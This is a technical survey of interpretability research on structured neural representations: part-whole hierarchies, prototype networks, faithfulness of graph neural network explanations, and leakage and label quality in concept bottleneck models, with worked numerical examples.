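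Hinton expected that GLOM, if it could be made to work, would make the representations of transformer-like systems much more interpretable. A reader could colour in the islands at each level to see how the system had divided up the picture. But the vector (1, 2) does not itself indicate a door, so people would have to find names by using a probe or looking at many examples, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In a real system, the vectors within an island would also be only nearly identical, so the reader would have to choose a cut-off, and a different cut-off could give a different tree. GLOM solves the headlight problem by letting the two vectors be similar without being equal, but this means giving up fixed types that a person could label once.

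GLOM was a thought experiment. Hinton's paper opens with the statement that it "does not describe a working system".

### A five-level face

Five years later, in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, Modi and Rawat (2026) write that an implementation of GLOM has remained elusive, and present their own. They represent the relation between a part and a whole by the angle between their vectors, which they call a canonical lock. For example, a lip's vector might point at 10° and the face's at 40°. If both vectors later turn by 90°, the angle between them is still 30°, so the relation is unchanged. An angle of zero would be useless, because both vectors would point in the same direction and the two levels would merge.

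The evidence that networks find such locks is thin. In a toy experiment with one whole and three parts, the parts' vectors settled at right angles to the whole after about 30 steps from one starting arrangement and 60 from another. Modi and Rawat drew a straight line through these two points, and it correctly predicted about 22 steps for a third arrangement. They acknowledge the objection that random vectors in a large space are nearly at right angles anyway. They reply that a network can learn whatever angles a designer specifies, but the lock would then be built in rather than discovered.

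The main demonstration parses a face at five levels. The finest level has 11 classes, including the left eyebrow, the upper lip and the hair. The next has seven, because the two eyebrows merge into "eyebrows", the two eyes into "eyes", and the lips and inner mouth into "mouth". Further merging gives five classes, then three, and finally just face and background. A reader can trace any pixel through the levels, for example left eyebrow → eyebrows → upper face → face → face.

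These paths are easy to read and their nodes have names, but Modi and Rawat fixed the hierarchy of labels in advance. They trained five classifiers on it, one per level. The reader sees the classifiers' outputs, but not the dense vectors or the angles between them. Anyone could also derive the four coarser levels from the finest one with a lookup table, so the parse contains little more than an ordinary 11-class segmentation of the face.

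The accuracies for the one reported face are 91.9%, 90.0%, 91.6%, 96.9% and 98.2%, from the finest level to the coarsest. Accuracy should not drop from the finest level to the next, because a pixel correctly labeled "left eyebrow" should also be correctly labeled "eyebrows". If the figures count pixels, at least 1.9% of pixels were right at the finest level and wrong at the second, so their labels contradict the tree. This can happen because the method doesn't force a pixel's five labels to be consistent.

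Modi and Rawat also say that a transformer's layers do not form part-whole hierarchies by themselves. Their previous system assumed that they do, an assumption that "quickly proved to be wrong". They publish no measurements for this, and they cite an earlier study by Modi that found islands of agreement in a video transformer trained only for recognition. They leave their quantitative results to a later paper, including those for their claim that their system can learn from a single training image.

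### Slots for objects

Other systems try to represent whole objects but not their parts. In 2020, Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced slot attention, which gives a network a fixed number of vectors called slots. The slots compete for each region of an image, because their shares of it must add up to 1. After a few rounds, each slot should describe one object. The network typically learns this by reconstructing images, without labels.

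This comes close to the "object representations" that Greff and colleagues wanted, which keep objects separate but represent each one densely. A reader can display the region that each slot covers, but has to probe the slot to learn what it encodes. Slots also have no part-of relations, so one may hold a car and another a wheel without any link between them. Modi and Rawat add that someone has to choose the number of slots beforehand and that a single slot sometimes covers several objects.

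The Neural Concept Binder, which Wolfgang Stammer and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes slots easier to inspect. It divides each slot into blocks that tend to encode different properties, such as colour and shape. It then clusters the contents of each block across many images and replaces each block's dense values with the label of the nearest cluster. A red cube might be coded as cluster 4 in block 1 and cluster 7 in block 2. A person can look at typical images for cluster 4 in block 1, decide that it means red, and merge or delete clusters that make no sense. Stammer and colleagues tested the codes on Sudoku puzzles with pictures of objects in place of digits, using a symbolic solver that needs discrete inputs.

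The nodes are therefore no longer dense when a reader or solver uses them, though a dense network still chooses the clusters. The edges, which link an object to its properties, come from the block design. Extending them to parts within parts would require another mechanism.

### "This looks like that"

Part prototypes instead explain a classification by comparison with examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chaofan Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that learns prototype vectors, each tied to a patch of a training image. To classify a bird, the network finds the patch of the new photograph most similar to each prototype, then scores each species by a weighted sum of the similarities. A user sees the two patches side by side, for instance a wing in the photograph and a wing from the training set. The network is trained with only species labels. The hierarchy has one step,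 from prototype to class, and its edges are numerical weights.

The weighted sum is exact, so the last step of the explanation is faithful. The claim that one patch looks like another is less reliable, because the network compares dense vectors while the user compares pictures. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that tiny, deliberate changes to an image, and even JPEG compression artifacts, could make ProtoPNet match patches that look nothing alike to a person. A user who sees two wings may also think they matched because of their shape when the network responded to their colour.

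In *Beyond Patches* (2026), Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues argued that small patches of fixed size cut up larger parts and lead to repetitive explanations, and that using slots directly often gives ambiguous or fragmented regions. Their network, PCMNet, instead learns regions without part labels, by assigning each location in the image to one of several parts or to the background. It then clusters the vectors for each part within each class, so "headlight" might split into round and rectangular headlights. The cluster centres are its concepts, and their similarities to a new image feed into the class scores.

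To test faithfulness, Alehdaghi and colleagues removed the most important concepts and measured how far each network's performance fell. On a set of car photographs, removing one concept lowered PCMNet's performance by 59 points, compared with about 9 for ProtoPNet and for a related network called PIP-Net. Removing five lowered it by 92 points for PCMNet, 80 for ProtoPNet and 93 for PIP-Net. The large gap after one removal mainly shows that PCMNet relies on a single concept while the others rely on several. Relying on one concept makes the explanation shorter, but a network that uses five prototypes and displays all five is no less faithful.

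PCMNet's class scores also include a term computed from a dense vector for everything outside the parts. Someone who reads only the list of concepts misses whatever this term contributes. The clusters have no verbal labels, so the paper's descriptions of them, such as "lofty fenders", are interpretations.

The list of concepts is also long. PCMNet needed 3,092 concepts to classify 196 kinds of car. Merging similar concepts cut the list to 454, but accuracy fell from 90% to 75%.

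### Graphs over pieces of an image

None of these prototypes records how one part relates to another, which matters when two species have the same parts in different arrangements. *Transitivity Recovering Decompositions* (Chaudhuri, Mancini and colleagues, 2023) proposed a classifier, TRD, that represents each image as a graph and compares it with a graph for each class.

The nodes are views of the image: one of the whole object and 64 small random crops. A conventional network turns each view into a dense vector z. TRD links every pair of crops, with a starting value of

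1 ÷ |zᵢ · zⱼ|

If the vectors for a wing and a head have an inner product of 0.25, their edge starts with a weight of 4. Two crops of the same wing with an inner product of 0.8 start with a weight of 1.25. This is meant to strengthen links between pieces that complement each other. A graph network then adjusts the nodes and edges. TRD clusters the adjusted nodes and edges from each class's training images to build a typical graph for that class, and assigns a new image to the class whose graph most closely matches the image's own.

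TRD was as accurate as the best earlier methods. On a standard bird dataset it scored 92.1%, against 92.0% for a predecessor without readable graphs. Its explanations scored higher for relevance to the prediction than those of three post-hoc explainers for graph networks. When Chaudhuri and colleagues replaced half the crops with crops from other classes, TRD's accuracy held up better than the predecessor's, at 71% against 64%.

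Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the result as fully interpretable, which is too generous. The 65 views form 2,080 possible pairs, but the published drawings show only the six most influential views. Each crop has an eighth of the object's width and height, so it may contain half an eye or a bit of plain feather. The edges are learned vectors, and the drawings reduce each one to a single strength. A thick line between a beak and a wing means that the pair matters for the classification, but it doesn't show whether the beak is above the wing, near it or the same colour. The model isn't trained to find part-of relations, and the graph has no labels for them. One published graph links a bird's wing to the sky, which the researchers identify as a spurious correlation. Exposing this link is a point in the graph's favour.

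### A concept graph for a whole vision model

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, has named nodes and covers images of every kind. It starts from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and splits each image into 196 patches. A sparse autoencoder describes each patch with about 12 active concepts out of 8,192. This is a "Matryoshka" autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls. It is trained to reconstruct the patch as well as it can from the first 65 or so concepts alone, and also from progressively larger groups that include them. This pushes general concepts towards the front and leaves the details to later ones.

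The edges come after training. To decide whether "car" is a parent of "wheel", Wittenmayer and colleagues take all the patches where "wheel" is active and compute

(strength of "wheel" where "car" is also active) ÷ (total strength of "wheel")

Suppose "wheel" is active in three patches, with strengths 2, 1 and 1, and "car" is active in the first two. The patches where both are active contain 3 of the 4 units of "wheel" activation, or 0.75, which just reaches the threshold for an edge. Counting within patches helps to avoid false links between things like cows and fields, which often appear in the same photograph but less often in the same patch. The researchers set the threshold by inspecting the resulting hierarchies and choosing the lowest value that kept out spurious children.

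The relations are emergent, but not all of them are part-of relations. The children of "motor car" include alloy wheels, which are a part, and military vehicles, which are a kind. "Vintage lace" has children linked by material, and "electricity" has "solar panel" and "charging". All these edges look the same, so a reader can't tell from the graph alone which children share the properties of cars in general.

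People in a user study rated most of the linked pairs they saw as mostly or fully related. The direction of the links is less certain. Wittenmayer and colleagues used a language model to assess 1,000 pairs. It judged both concepts to be coherent in 727 pairs and found a clear parent and child in 376. It agreed with CFM's direction in 300, which is 80% of the clear cases but only 30% of the sample. The model's instructions defined a child as either a kind of the parent or a part of it.

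The researchers name each concept by comparing its direction with CLIP's vectors for a large vocabulary. This fails for detailed concepts, because their directions encode only what the general ones leave out. For example, the concept for baked potatoes was named "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. Adding the direction of its parent, "potatoes", changed the name to "baked potato", so here the graph made a label more accurate. The researchers list several kinds of mistakes that remain. Some names are close but wrong, such as "accessory fruit". Some concepts respond to a texture or shape that has no common name, so they get the name of a similar-looking object, such as "pigs knuckles". In the hierarchy under "sun lounger", the links make sense but several children have names that are far too general.

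CFM's concept nodes take part in the computation. A simple classifier that uses only these concepts reached 78.9% on ImageNet, against 80.2% for one that used CLIP's dense vectors. CFM's edges do not take part in the computation, so they organise the vocabulary but don't explain the classifier's decisions. The edges of the Visual Concept Connectome, by contrast, measure the effect of one concept on another.

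Wittenmayer and colleagues also tested whether people could use the names to control a model. They attached a language model that writes captions, switched off the concepts whose names matched an object, and checked whether the object disappeared from the caption. This worked 77% of the time for trains, compared with 6% for a method that removed the direction of the word "train" from the dense vectors. For forks, it worked 24% of the time, compared with 62% for the other method. Averaged over all images, switching off named concepts succeeded more often by five percentage points, but another AI model, rather than a person, had picked the concepts.

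## Is a model that takes a graph as input interpretable?

CFM had to find its nodes in photographs, and Wittenmayer and colleagues added the edges after training. A molecule already comes as a graph. Its atoms are nodes, its bonds are edges of types such as single and double, and a chemist can read the whole graph. A graph neural network takes such a graph as input, but the explicit edges aren't enough to make the model interpretable, because its first layer starts blending the nodes and edges into dense vectors.

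### Two rounds of message passing

A graph neural network gives every node a vector and updates all the vectors in rounds, a procedure called message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, divide each round into three steps:

1. **Message.** For each pair of linked nodes, the network computes a message from their two vectors and the type of the edge.
2. **Aggregate.** Each node combines the messages that reach it, for instance by adding them.
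3. **Update.** The network computes the node's new vector from its old one and the combined message.

In the parked car example without the handle, the wheel and the door are parts of the car, and the wheel is next to the door. Suppose a part-of edge passes the part's vector to the whole unchanged, while a next-to edge passes vectors in both directions with their two numbers swapped. Each node adds what it receives to its own vector.

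| | Wheel | Door | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After round 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| After round 2 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |

In round 1 the car receives (1, 0) from the wheel and (0, 1) from the door. In round 2 it receives (2, 0) and (0, 2), which the next-to edge has already altered. So that edge changes the car's vector even though it doesn't connect to the car.

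If we now delete the next-to edge and start the wheel at (1.5, 0) and the door at (0, 1.5), the wheel and door receive no messages, so they don't change, and the car goes from (1, 1) to (2.5, 2.5) to (4, 4). Two different graphs have produced the same vector for the car, so nobody could tell from (4, 4) whether the wheel was next to the door.

Real networks learn a transformation for each edge type, use far longer vectors and include a non-linear step. Some, such as the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), are designed to be injective, meaning different neighbourhoods get different vectors. That would prevent the collision, but the vector would still be as hard to read as Smolensky's dense version of "John loves the girl".

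### Picking out a subgraph afterwards

GNNExplainer is a post-hoc method that looks for a small part of the input graph sufficient to produce the network's answer. It multiplies each edge by a mask value between 0 and 1, adjusts these values by gradient descent, and then removes the edges with low values. If the edges have types, each type gets its own mask, so the selected edges keep their labels.

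The method tries to maximise the mutual information between the answer and the subgraph:

MI = H(answer) − H(answer | subgraph)

H measures uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the network is trained, so the method only has to minimise the network's uncertainty when its input is only the subgraph. In practice it minimises −log p plus a size penalty, where p is the probability that the network assigns to its original answer when given the masked graph. Suppose the network still predicts "car" with probability 0.88 when only the two part-of edges remain, but with probability 0.3 when only the next-to edge remains. The values of −log p are 0.13 and 1.20, so the part-of edges score better.

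As with a heat map, a good score doesn't show what the network does with the selected part, such as whether it counts the wheel and the door or checks how they fit together.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on four sets of artificial graphs to which they had added small patterns: five-node "houses" in two sets, six-node rings in one and 3-by-3 grids in one. The node labels depended on these patterns, so the researchers counted the patterns' edges as the correct explanation. Across the four sets, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than the alternatives. For molecules that cause mutations in bacteria, it picked out carbon rings and the groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already associate with mutations. Both tests compare the explanation with what a person expects the network to use, but a network can reach the right answer in some other way.

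*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey et al., 2025) shows that the mask values often follow a simple rule. If strengthening an edge always raises the score of the predicted class, the best mask value is 1, and if it always lowers the score, the best value is 0. This condition is strict, but it held surprisingly often in the paper's experiments. The explanation therefore leaves out edges that count against the predicted class, along with irrelevant ones. A chemist who sees that a bond is missing from the explanation can't tell whether the network ignored it or counted it as evidence against the prediction.

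A small, perfectly faithful subgraph may not exist. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. The paper proves that when an injective network classifies a whole graph, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph. When it classifies a single node, the only one is everything within k steps of that node, where k is the network's number of message-passing rounds. These explanations would be the same whatever the network had learned.

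One can settle for a small, roughly faithful explanation, but the result then depends on how one measures faithfulness. When Azzolin and colleagues changed which edits their test made to the graphs, two of the three networks they were comparing swapped ranks. One common measure also barely changed when explanations were padded, giving 18 points out of 100 to those containing the top 30% of the graph and 21 to those containing the top 90%. Azzolin and colleagues' own measure, designed to penalise irrelevant edges, fell from 54 to 34 over the same range.

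### Networks that explain themselves

Self-explaining graph networks are meant to avoid these problems. An extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier computes the answer from that subgraph alone. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found in early experiments that the faithfulness of these explanations varied too much between datasets to be taken for granted, even though the design seems to guarantee it.

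Message passing is one reason. If the extractor shows the user only the car node but passes the vector (4, 4) to the classifier, the wheel and the door still influence the answer. Information also leaks when "unimportant" edges keep a small weight instead of zero, or when the classifier averages over all the nodes at the end. Azzolin and colleagues tried to close these leaks in several existing designs. Averaging only over the nodes in the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Setting the weights of unimportant edges to exactly zero helped one design, RAGE, on all the tasks they tried, but it ruined the training of another, GSAT, whose accuracy on one artificial task fell from 92% to 53%.

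Message passing can also make an explanation change when it is fed back into the network that produced it. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* and found that some edges dropped out and others appeared. The extractor scores each edge from its nodes' vectors, which depend on the neighbours, so weakening the neighbours changes the scores.

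The edges that determined the label mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some irrelevant edges shifted. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network learns a definite signal for some edges, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. Their correction lowers an edge's score in proportion to how much it moved. Suppose one edge's score changes from 0.90 to 0.85, and another's from 0.95 to 0.35. With a correction strength of 1, the corrected scores are 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86 and 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so the stable edge now ranks first.

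They tested the correction on four network designs and four datasets. It improved agreement with the known explanations in all 16 combinations, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and required 4–6% more computation. Results on a measure of faithfulness were mixed.

### Explanations unrelated to the answer

A stable explanation can still have nothing to do with how the network reached its answer. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*, use graphs of red and blue nodes in which the task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant. Consider this network:

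- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and otherwise the green node.
- The classifier answers "more blue" if it receives the violet node and "not more blue" if it receives the green one.

The network is always right, and its classifier uses only the explanation. But the explanation consists of a node that appears in every graph. The extractor does the counting, which the explanation doesn't show, and selects a node that encodes the answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that networks of this kind can achieve the best possible result under the training objectives of five published designs, so training doesn't favor explanations that reflect how the network reached its answer.

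Common tests can fail to detect the trick. For example, suppose the network selects the green node in a graph that also has three red nodes and two blue ones. If a tester erases everything except the green node, there are zero red and zero blue nodes, the extractor selects green again, and the answer stays the same. A test that deletes only edges also fails to detect the trick, because the counts don't depend on edges.

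Azzolin and colleagues therefore keep the explanation, restore many combinations of the other nodes and edges, and reject the explanation if any combination changes the answer. For example, keeping green, violet, both blue nodes and one red node would change the answer to "more blue".

They then trained existing designs in the usual way, with settings that encouraged short explanations. The tasks were the coloured graphs, handwritten digits converted to graphs, and sentences labelled by sentiment.

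| Task | Design | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | Typically highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 87% | green and violet nodes |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2% | the digit |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 50% | punctuation and common words |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4% | emotional words |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | the whole sentence |

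The same design can give faithful explanations on one task and misleading ones on another, and you can't tell which from its accuracy. The rejection rates are not exact counts of bad explanations, because restoring odd fragments can produce a graph unlike any in training, which may be enough to change the answer. The test also can't detect padding, so GSAT gets a perfect score by highlighting every word. Still, explanations that highlight background and punctuation are hard to defend.

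A developer could also produce such explanations on purpose. Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to display irrelevant nodes that the researchers had chosen, and on a set of molecules GSAT's accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%. A lender could use the same technique to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute.

Explanations of whole classes may also be unfaithful. ProtGNN and PGIB learn typical subgraphs, or prototypes, for each class. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that masking the prototypes with the highest weights did not change these models' predictions as it should have if the prototypes explained the classes faithfully. Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their test is fair.

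### Rules that keep the atoms in view

Some researchers have dropped message passing between dense vectors altogether. SymGraph, which Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Message Passing*, computes its answer from counts and rules. The NO₂ group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens and usually a carbon, is a convenient illustration:

1. **Shape.** SymGraph takes the neighbourhood of each atom and gives its shape a code. Here the shape is a centre with three neighbours that aren't linked to one another.
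2. **Positions.** It groups positions that are interchangeable by symmetry. The centre is one group and the three neighbours are another.
3. **Contents.** It counts the features in each group, which gives one nitrogen in the centre, and two oxygens and a carbon around it.
4. **Local rule.** A small decision tree sorts neighbourhoods of this shape by their counts. One branch might require a nitrogen in the centre and more than one oxygen around it.
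5. **Global rule.** SymGraph counts how many atoms in the molecule satisfy each local rule, and a second decision tree predicts the label from these totals.

A chemist can trace a prediction back to the totals that led to it, the atoms behind each total and the conditions those atoms met. The rules are the whole computation, so the answer can't leak in through a separate extractor. On the mutation data, the rules included aromatic nitro groups, nitroso groups and three-membered rings, all of which chemists had already linked to DNA damage. GraphTrail, a post-hoc method that extracts rules from a trained graph network, produced a cluster of unconnected hydrogen atoms, which is chemically impossible.

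SymGraph can use either a single tree for the last step or a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. Geng and colleagues compared both with GIN:

| Task | GIN | SymGraph, one tree | SymGraph, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (causes mutations) | 83.0% | 81.4% | 84.8% |
| NCI1 (chemical compounds) | 81.2% | 76.8% | 84.7% |
| BBBP (enters the brain from the blood) | 87.7% | 87.1% | 89.5% |
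| PROTEINS (enzyme or not) | 68.5% | 72.9% | 78.9% |

The forest wins on every dataset, but Geng and colleagues call it a "gray-box" because they interpret it with importance scores, which don't let a user follow a prediction step by step. A user can follow the single tree's predictions this way, but it trails GIN on all three sets of molecules, by between 0.6 and 4.4 points. Those losses are small for a model whose steps a person can check. The tree's lead on proteins is doubtful, because other researchers have reported about 76% for GIN on that dataset. Geng and colleagues did not ask chemists to use the rules to predict or correct the model's answers.

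The structure also makes the model more accurate. When Geng and colleagues grouped atoms only by their distance from the centre instead of by interchangeable positions, accuracy fell by about three points.

### Symbolic but unreadable

A system can also use logical rules throughout and still be hard to read. *Symbolic Graph Intelligence* (Blakely, 2025) encodes each graph as a list of 6,400 bits, about a fifth of them set to 1. Every atom type and bond type has its own code. The system binds two codes by comparing them bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 0110. Binding 0110 with 1010 recovers 1100. The system encodes each edge by binding the codes for its two atoms and its bond. It then merges all the edge codes into one list by keeping the positions where 1 occurs most often.

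A Tsetlin machine then classifies the list. It learns up to 500 rules called clauses, each of which requires certain bits to be 1 and others to be 0. The clauses that match cast weighted votes for each class. Blakely reports 90.1% accuracy on MUTAG, a small set of molecules, against 92.6% for a graph network, and 77.2% against 76.0% on PROTEINS. On NCI1 the system reached only 61.3%, against 82.7% for GIN. He used the same settings for every dataset and took the competing figures from earlier papers, so small differences mean little, but the gap on NCI1 is about 21 points.

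A clause might require bit 212 to be 1 and bit 4,071 to be 0. Anyone can check that, but neither bit stands for an atom or a bond, because each depends on several codes that are bound together and then merged with those of other edges. To explain a prediction, Blakely collects the bits that the matching clauses used most and finds the node whose code is closest to them. One node's code matches exactly in his 12-bit example, but in a real molecule many edges affect the same bits, and a close match shows only that two codes are similar. To find out whether an atom affected the prediction, a user would have to remove it and run the classifier again.

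Blakely's system and a graph neural network both start from a graph that a chemist can read, but they lose the separate atoms and bonds before they compute an answer. SymGraph keeps them until the end, so a user can trace its predictions. Explicit structure in the input makes a model more interpretable than a dense embedding only if the computation preserves that structure.

SymGraph also has an advantage few other systems share, because the nodes in its input are atoms that chemists have already identified, such as nitrogen. With a photograph, a neural network would first have to find and name the nodes.

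## Do concept bottleneck models mean what their labels say?

A designer can choose a set of named concepts in advance and train a network to detect them in photographs, which don't come divided into named nodes as molecules do. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). An encoder turns the image into a list of scores between 0 and 1, one for each concept, such as "crest" or "black wings". A predictor computes the answer from those scores alone, often as a weighted sum. A user who disagrees with a score can change it and run the predictor again.

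### One prediction and one correction

Suppose a model has to tell two red birds apart. A northern cardinal has a crest, while a male scarlet tanager has black wings and no crest. Let f add up these scores:

- cardinal: 4 × crest + 1 × red belly
- tanager: 4 × black wings + 1 × red belly

For a photograph of a cardinal in the shade, g gives 0.3 for "crest", 0.6 for "black wings" and 0.9 for "red belly". The cardinal's total is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 and the tanager's is 2.4 + 0.9 = 3.3, so the model predicts "tanager". The user can see that "black wings" supplied most of the tanager's total. The user also sees a crest in the photograph and sets that score to 1. This raises the cardinal's total to 4.9, above the tanager's 3.3, and the prediction changes to "cardinal".

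Researchers call such a correction an intervention. It works here because f uses a high score for "crest" the way the user does, as a sign that the bird has a crest, but training doesn't guarantee this.

### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts and f learns to predict the species from the correct concept labels. After training, f instead receives estimated probabilities, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) points out. In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f learns from g's scores. According to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), this is the only difference between the two methods.

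Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

A small λ gives more weight to correct answers than to correct concepts. Errors in predicting the species now change g as well as f, so training can push g to put extra information about the species into the concept scores.

The three training methods score almost the same on the usual measure of label accuracy. On bird photographs, Koh and colleagues found an average concept error of 3.4% for both independent and sequential training and 3.1% for joint training.

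### What a score can add to its name

Take two species that both have stripes. The encoder gives "striped" a score of 0.55 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Both scores are above 0.5, so a reader concludes that both birds are striped, which is true. But f can compute

10 × striped − 7.5

This gives −2 for the first species and +2 for the second, so f can tell them apart perfectly using a concept they share. The extra information in the concept's score is called leakage. If a user confirms that the first bird is striped by raising its score from 0.55 to 1, the result becomes 2.5 and the model switches to the wrong species.

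With independent training, f is not exposed to the difference between 0.55 and 0.95, so it can't learn to use it. With sequential training, f can learn to use any such difference that g happens to produce. With joint training, g can also learn to produce differences that f can use.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in this example. It wouldn't help if g had recognised the species first and then filled in the concepts typical of it, because the pattern of zeros and ones could still identify the species.

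Researchers measure leakage as a difference in mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

task leakage = I(score; answer) − I(true concept; answer)

If the two striped species are equally common, the true concept gives no information about which one is in the photograph, while the score gives one bit, so the task leakage is one bit. Leakage between concepts is calculated the same way, with another concept in place of the answer.

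*Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimates task leakage at 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. The estimate for an energy-based model was only 0.002, but this model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A model can therefore have a low leakage score even when its concepts are completely unfaithful to how it makes predictions.

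### Bottlenecks with meaningless names

Many recent models avoid labelling concepts by hand. A language model generates the concepts, and a model such as CLIP scores how well each one matches the image. In many of these systems, both g and f are linear, meaning they only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results.

This makes the concept names almost irrelevant. Suppose the image vector is (2, 5), and the bottleneck has two concepts called "yeoxs" and "hboxpfschan". The first adds the two numbers and the second subtracts them, giving 7 and −3. A linear f can recover the original numbers, since (7 − 3) ÷ 2 = 2 and (7 + 3) ÷ 2 = 5. It can then classify the image as if the bottleneck weren't there.

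Those two names come from an experiment in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) that replaced the concepts with random strings or with terms from Roman law. Linear bottlenecks still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. These models therefore fail a practical test based on Drew McDermott's advice to rename a program's parts with meaningless codes.

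Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step inside g so that f could no longer undo the concept layer by simple algebra. Accuracy then depended on the concepts, and using random strings instead lowered it by about 25 percentage points. This is an improvement, but the model with sensible concepts scored 85%, so the one with random strings must still have scored about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among the 100 classes.

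They also proposed checking a concept set before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores and measure how evenly activity is spread among them. Relevant concepts should give a lower value, because only a few of them should stand out. The highest possible value is 4.61. On bird photographs, attributes chosen by people gave 4.31, Roman law terms 4.49 and random strings 4.55. The order is right, but the gap between the bird attributes and the legal terms is small, given that legal terms are irrelevant to bird photographs.

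### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Most research on concept bottlenecks uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators marked which of 312 attributes they saw in each photograph. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and gave every photograph of a species the same labels, by majority vote. If most photographs of a species show its red legs, "red legs" counts as present even in a photograph where a branch hides them.

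Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species-level labels agree with what annotators saw in only about 82% of cases. A model whose outputs matched what was visible would therefore score about 82% on the standard test of concept accuracy. Published models score about 95%, which they can only do by recognising the species and predicting attributes that aren't visible in the image. A high score on this test is thus partly evidence that a model's concept outputs don't mean what their labels say.

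The choice of labels also changes how much the concepts seem to explain. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) gave a linear classifier the 112 correct species-level labels, and it identified every species. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels for individual photographs, the best reached 37.5% accuracy, while standard bottlenecks exceed 70%. The bottlenecks may use shades of colour and shape that a yes-or-no label can't record, and each photograph had only one annotator. So 37.5% isn't a ceiling, but the large gap still needs an explanation.

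Some of the gap comes from information that bypasses the concept scores. A concept embedding model identified 76.9% of the birds, but a new classifier given only its concept scores identified 69.7%. The missing information was in the vectors behind the scores, which users don't normally see. With labels for individual photographs, this difference grew from 7 to 15 points. For an ordinary bottleneck, the difference was only 4 points, or 1 point with labels for individual photographs.

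More of the gap comes from information in the scores. Saralajew and colleagues built encoders that could process only a small patch of the image at a time, then measured how well the resulting concept scores identified the species.

| What the encoder sees | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
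| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Going from the whole image to the largest patches lowered concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. This suggests that much of the species information in the original scores came from outside the part that each concept describes. The networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the effect of patch size. Joint training restored some of the species information, raising the 33-pixel version's species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but its concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

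Small patches also let the researchers see where each score came from. The strongest patch was near the head for 80% of head concepts, but near the body for only 18% of body concepts, for which it was usually near the head instead. The head is a good guide to the species, and species-level labels assign the same concepts to every photograph of a species. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the figure for the body to 46%, but the figure was still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

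A concept such as "striped tail" names a part and one of its properties. A graph could connect the two with an edge, and its designer could require the evidence for "striped" to come from the tail region. An ordinary bottleneck represents "striped tail" as a single number, and nothing in the architecture links that number to a tail.

The last test blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than with a blur in a random place. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so a user would have seen a different species while the concept scores given as reasons stayed almost the same.

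### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing every leak also causes avoidable mistakes, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier omits "scales", a leak-free model will have trouble recognising reptiles because it can't use information from outside the list.

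Marcou and colleagues measured losses in accuracy that support this premise. They compared an unconstrained network with a strict bottleneck, which rounds its scores, and with their own model, which adds 20 unnamed variables to the concepts.

| Task | Named concepts | Unconstrained network | Strict bottleneck | With unnamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 71.8% |
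| Birds | 22 | 64.8% | 47.9% | 68.2% |
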